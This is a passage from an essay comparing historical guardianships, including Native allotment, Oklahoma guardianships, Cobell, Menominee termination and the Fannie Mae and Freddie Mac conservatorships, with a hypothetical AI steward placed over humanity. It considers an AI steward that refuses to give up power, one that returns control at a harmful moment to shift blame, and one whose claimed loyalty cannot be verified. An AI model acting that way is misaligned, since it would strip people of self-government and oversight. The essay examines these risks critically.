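The Supreme Court made this kind of conduct very hard to challenge in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903). Congress had decided to divide the shared lands of the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache into individual plots and sell what was left to settlers. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, objected that a treaty forbade any sale without the signatures of three-quarters of the adult men. The Court ruled that Congress could override the treaty, presumed it had acted in good faith, and called the policy a "mere change in the form of investment". This policy, known as allotment, reduced Native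 land nationally from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934.

Officials often kept individual plots in trust because they considered the owners incompetent to manage them. From 1906, however, they could declare an owner competent and give him full title, after which he could sell the land and had to pay tax on it. In 1917 the federal commissioner of Indian affairs decided that adults with less than half "Indian blood" would generally count as competent. Many owners soon lost their land to buyers or tax collectors. Ancestry is no evidence of whether someone can manage a farm, but the new test brought a great deal of land onto the market.

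In Oklahoma, Native people with land or oil money went through proceedings much like Ruth's. The Dakota writer Zitkala-Ša and two colleagues investigated these proceedings in 1923. County judges, who faced election every two years, declared Native people incompetent and gave the guardianships to political friends as "plums". Guardians, lawyers, bankers and merchants then shared the estates. The proceedings had a petition, a judge and a guardian who owed legal duties to the ward, but everyone with power in the case could profit from a finding of incompetence, and the wards' own communities had no say in who became a judge.

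A later case went better for the wards. Elouise Cobell, a banker and member of the Blackfeet Nation, sued the federal government in 1996 over the accounts in which it held income, such as rents and oil royalties, from individual Native people's land. The government could not say how much it had collected or whether it had paid the right people. A federal judge found that it had breached its duties as trustee, and in 2009 it agreed to a settlement of $3.4 billion. About $1.5 billion was for the account holders, and most of the rest was to buy back land that inheritance had split into tiny shares.

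Cobell's case suggests that a guardian's own courts can sometimes hold it to account. The government could not dismiss the judges at will, and Cobell had good lawyers and could rely on the government's clear legal duty. Even so, she needed thirteen years to reach a settlement, and the records were too poor for anyone to establish how much the government owed. An AI steward that set up its own review body would have to make that body at least as independent as a federal court, and people would need a way to tell whether it had.

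The government has also ended its trust relationship with tribes against their wishes. Under a 1950s policy called termination, Congress chose to end federal protection for tribes it considered ready to manage without it. The Menominee of Wisconsin were among the first chosen, partly because they had a forest and a successful sawmill. After federal protection ended in 1961, their hospital closed, they had to pay new taxes, and they sold lakeside land to outsiders to raise money. They campaigned to reverse the decision, and Congress did so in 1973.

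The Menominee wanted to govern themselves and also wanted the United States to keep its treaty promises. Many Native nations want the same today and use the government's duties as trustee to hold it to its promises. This is hard to describe in terms of guardianship law, because Ruth's guardian gives back her authority and leaves, while a group that gave up land for a promise of protection may still need the protector to stay.

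### Two companies that stayed in conservatorship

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from American lenders, who can then lend the money again. In September 2008, as the housing market collapsed, the two companies could not continue without government help. Their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), became their conservator with the consent of both boards, according to its *History of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Conservatorships*. The agency took over the powers of their managers, directors and shareholders.

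This case avoids several problems with the others. Each company was clearly a group agent, and its directors could consent on its behalf. The companies really were incapable, at least in the sense that they could not do their job without public money, and racial prejudice played no part in the finding. The rescue also worked. The companies kept financing mortgages through the crisis and later returned to profit.

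FHFA (2008) said the conservatorship would end when the agency's director determined that the plan to make the company safe and solvent had succeeded, so the guardian would decide when the ward had recovered. FHFA also said it could not give an exact time frame. Twelve years later, its *History of Fannie Mae Freddie Conservatorships* still listed preparing for "eventual exits" among the agency's goals.

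By then the government had a large financial stake in the companies. The Treasury had supplied them with about $191 billion. In 2012 it and the FHFA changed the terms so that nearly all the companies' profits went to the Treasury, and by 2019 they had paid it about $301 billion. The payments counted as dividends, so they did not reduce what the Treasury could claim. The investor Michael Burry puts that claim at roughly $388 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Points To Recent Court Ruling And 2027–28 Ownership Review*. The Treasury had taken a huge risk when private investors would not, and it deserved a good return. But if Helen had lent Ruth $191, taken $301 from her pension and still claimed $388, a judge would want to review the terms of the loan.

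Shareholders sued, claiming that the FHFA had exceeded its statutory powers, but the Supreme Court rejected that claim in 2021, according to SCOTUSblog's *Collins v. Yellen*. The law bars courts from restraining the agency when it acts within its powers as conservator. According to a U.S. Courts summary of the ruling, the FHFA may act in the best interests of the company "or the Agency". Ruth's guardian may not choose her own interests over Ruth's.

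A separate lawsuit was more successful. In July 2026 a federal appeals court upheld an award of about $812 million against the FHFA for the 2012 change, and in October it refused to rehear the case. The award compensates shareholders but does not return control of the companies to them.

That October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration expected to deal with the companies' ownership in 2027 or 2028. In November, Pascus (2026) reported in *How the push to privatization fell apart* that the effort to release them from government oversight had faded. By then the arrangement, which had no fixed end, had lasted more than eighteen years.

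Money for the Treasury is only part of the reason. Bessent said his priority was to keep mortgage rates from rising relative to the government's borrowing costs. Investors are used to the government backing the companies, so releasing them might make home loans more expensive for millions of people. Officials could be blamed for that if they ended the conservatorship, and they risk very little by leaving it in place.

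Some corporate guardianships end quickly. Federal regulators took control of the failed bank IndyMac in July 2008 and sold it the following March. Investors were willing to buy it and other banks could do the same work, but nobody could easily replace Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. An AI that ran the world's power grids would be at least as hard to replace.

### What the guardians had in common

Each guardian wanted territory, land or income from its ward and had a good chance of getting it. Guardianship law already assumes that guardians may be tempted, but these cases also show that a guardian's interests can influence its judgment of the ward's readiness in either direction. Some guardians found reasons to keep control. But Britain found Iraq ready when that ended the League's supervision, and officials found Native landowners competent when buyers wanted their land.

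People would have to watch for an AI steward that returned a responsibility at the wrong moment, as well as one that refused to give up power. An AI might manage a dangerous technology for thirty years, then declare humanity ready to take over just as the technology became impossible to control. People would regain their authority and also get the blame. A human guardian can do this on a small scale by resigning just before the ward's money runs out, which is one reason courts ask for a final account.

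The outside reviewers differed mainly in what they could make the guardian do. The Mandates Commission had reports, petitions and some able members, but South Africa could ignore it. American courts had real power over officials, and Native account holders and shareholders eventually won money through them, but the money came years after the harm and the guardian stayed in place. None of these reviewers could simply replace the guardian, as Ruth's judge can.

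### Whether a loyal AI would be different

A defender of AI stewardship can reply that these guardians were mostly greedy and that many of their judgments of incapacity were racist. The Samoans and the Cherokee had governed themselves for centuries and did not need a guardian. A loyal AI would have no motive to take anyone's land, and it might assess people more fairly than the men who measured competence by ancestry. On this view, the history is evidence against imperialism but not against guardianship itself.

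Much of this is right. An AI with no use for oil royalties would not have behaved like the Oklahoma guardians, and the worst abuses in these cases depended on people who wanted to profit. If a petitioner could prove that an AI was loyal and that humanity was incapable, the history of empire would be a much weaker objection.

But the imperial guardians also claimed to be loyal, and some of them believed it. Suppose half of all would-be guardians are loyal, and that all the loyal ones say so, as do 95 per cent of the others. Someone who claims to be loyal then has about a 51 per cent chance of being loyal, compared with 50 per cent before the claim. The statesmen who accepted a "sacred trust" in 1919 gave the people they governed about as little information. An AI's claim to be loyal would be no more informative unless people could verify it.

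Some people in these systems seem to have meant well. In Pedersen's history, Lord Lugard, a British colonial administrator who served on the Mandates Commission, stands out for wanting to put indigenous interests first where he thought it feasible. But the Commission would not let people argue that they could rule themselves. Davis describes an assistant protector of Aboriginal people in the 1840s, in what is now Victoria, Australia. He had to report on his work twice a year, and he sent his superiors tables of how many Taungurung people attended his station each day. The figures were almost certainly a fantasy reflecting his hope that they would settle there and farm. He may have wanted nothing for himself, but his reports were wrong, and the people in them had no chance to correct them.

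A loyal AI could make the same mistake if it had a firm idea of what was good for people and measured its success by that idea. William Bain's historical work *The idea of trusteeship in international society* suggests why this is a particular danger for trustees. In Bain's view, trusteeship assumes that all peoples are moving in one direction, called progress, and that the trustee is further along. A trustee who believes this will tend to think that a ward that wants something different has not yet learned enough.

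Bain goes further, concluding that trusteeship remains imperial "no matter how enlightened or well intentioned it might be" (quoted in Lang 2004, a review of Bain's book *Between Anarchy and Society*). He thinks trusteeship cannot be reconciled with respect for human dignity, and that this respect does not depend on producing peace, wealth or happiness. If he is right, loyalty and good results would not be enough to justify an AI steward.

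Taken literally, this objection seems too strong. Bain sees the same idea behind the UN's missions in Cambodia, East Timor and Kosovo. In 1999, East Timor's people voted to leave Indonesia, and militias burned much of the country. The UN then governed it until handing over power in 2002. The UN made mistakes and often consulted the Timorese too little, but it is hard to believe that it should have stayed away out of respect for their dignity. The objection is more convincing against an arrangement that has no agreed end and whose wards cannot remove the trustee.

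The case of the mortgage companies is the best reply to the defender's point about racism. Their guardian had a sound diagnosis and the boards' consent, and its rescue succeeded, yet the conservatorship has outlasted the emergency by many years. The case doesn't show what a perfectly loyal guardian would have done, because the government had money at stake and the law let the FHFA consider its own interests. But officials who cared only about home buyers might also have put off the release year after year because they feared its effect on mortgage rates.

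### How far the cases can be trusted

These cases are too few to establish a general law about groups that become wards, and they are not a random sample. Historians have studied them closely partly because they went badly or lasted a long time. The Allied occupations of Japan and West Germany after the Second World War ended within about ten years and left working democracies. Guardianship over groups would look better if the list included those occupations, East Timor and IndyMac, and much worse if it included every colony whose rulers claimed to be civilising it.

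In the imperial cases, greed, racism and weak review occurred together, so nobody can tell how much of the harm each one caused. Racism played no part when companies were put under conservatorship, so those cases help separate its effects from the others. But a company cannot suffer or lose its homeland, so a long conservatorship does far less damage to it than foreign rule did to the Samoans or the Cherokee.

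There is also no comparison group. Western Samoa became independent in 1962, more than thirty years after nearly all its men had asked for freedom. If New Zealand had not ruled it, Western Samoa might have governed itself during those years, or another empire might have taken it.
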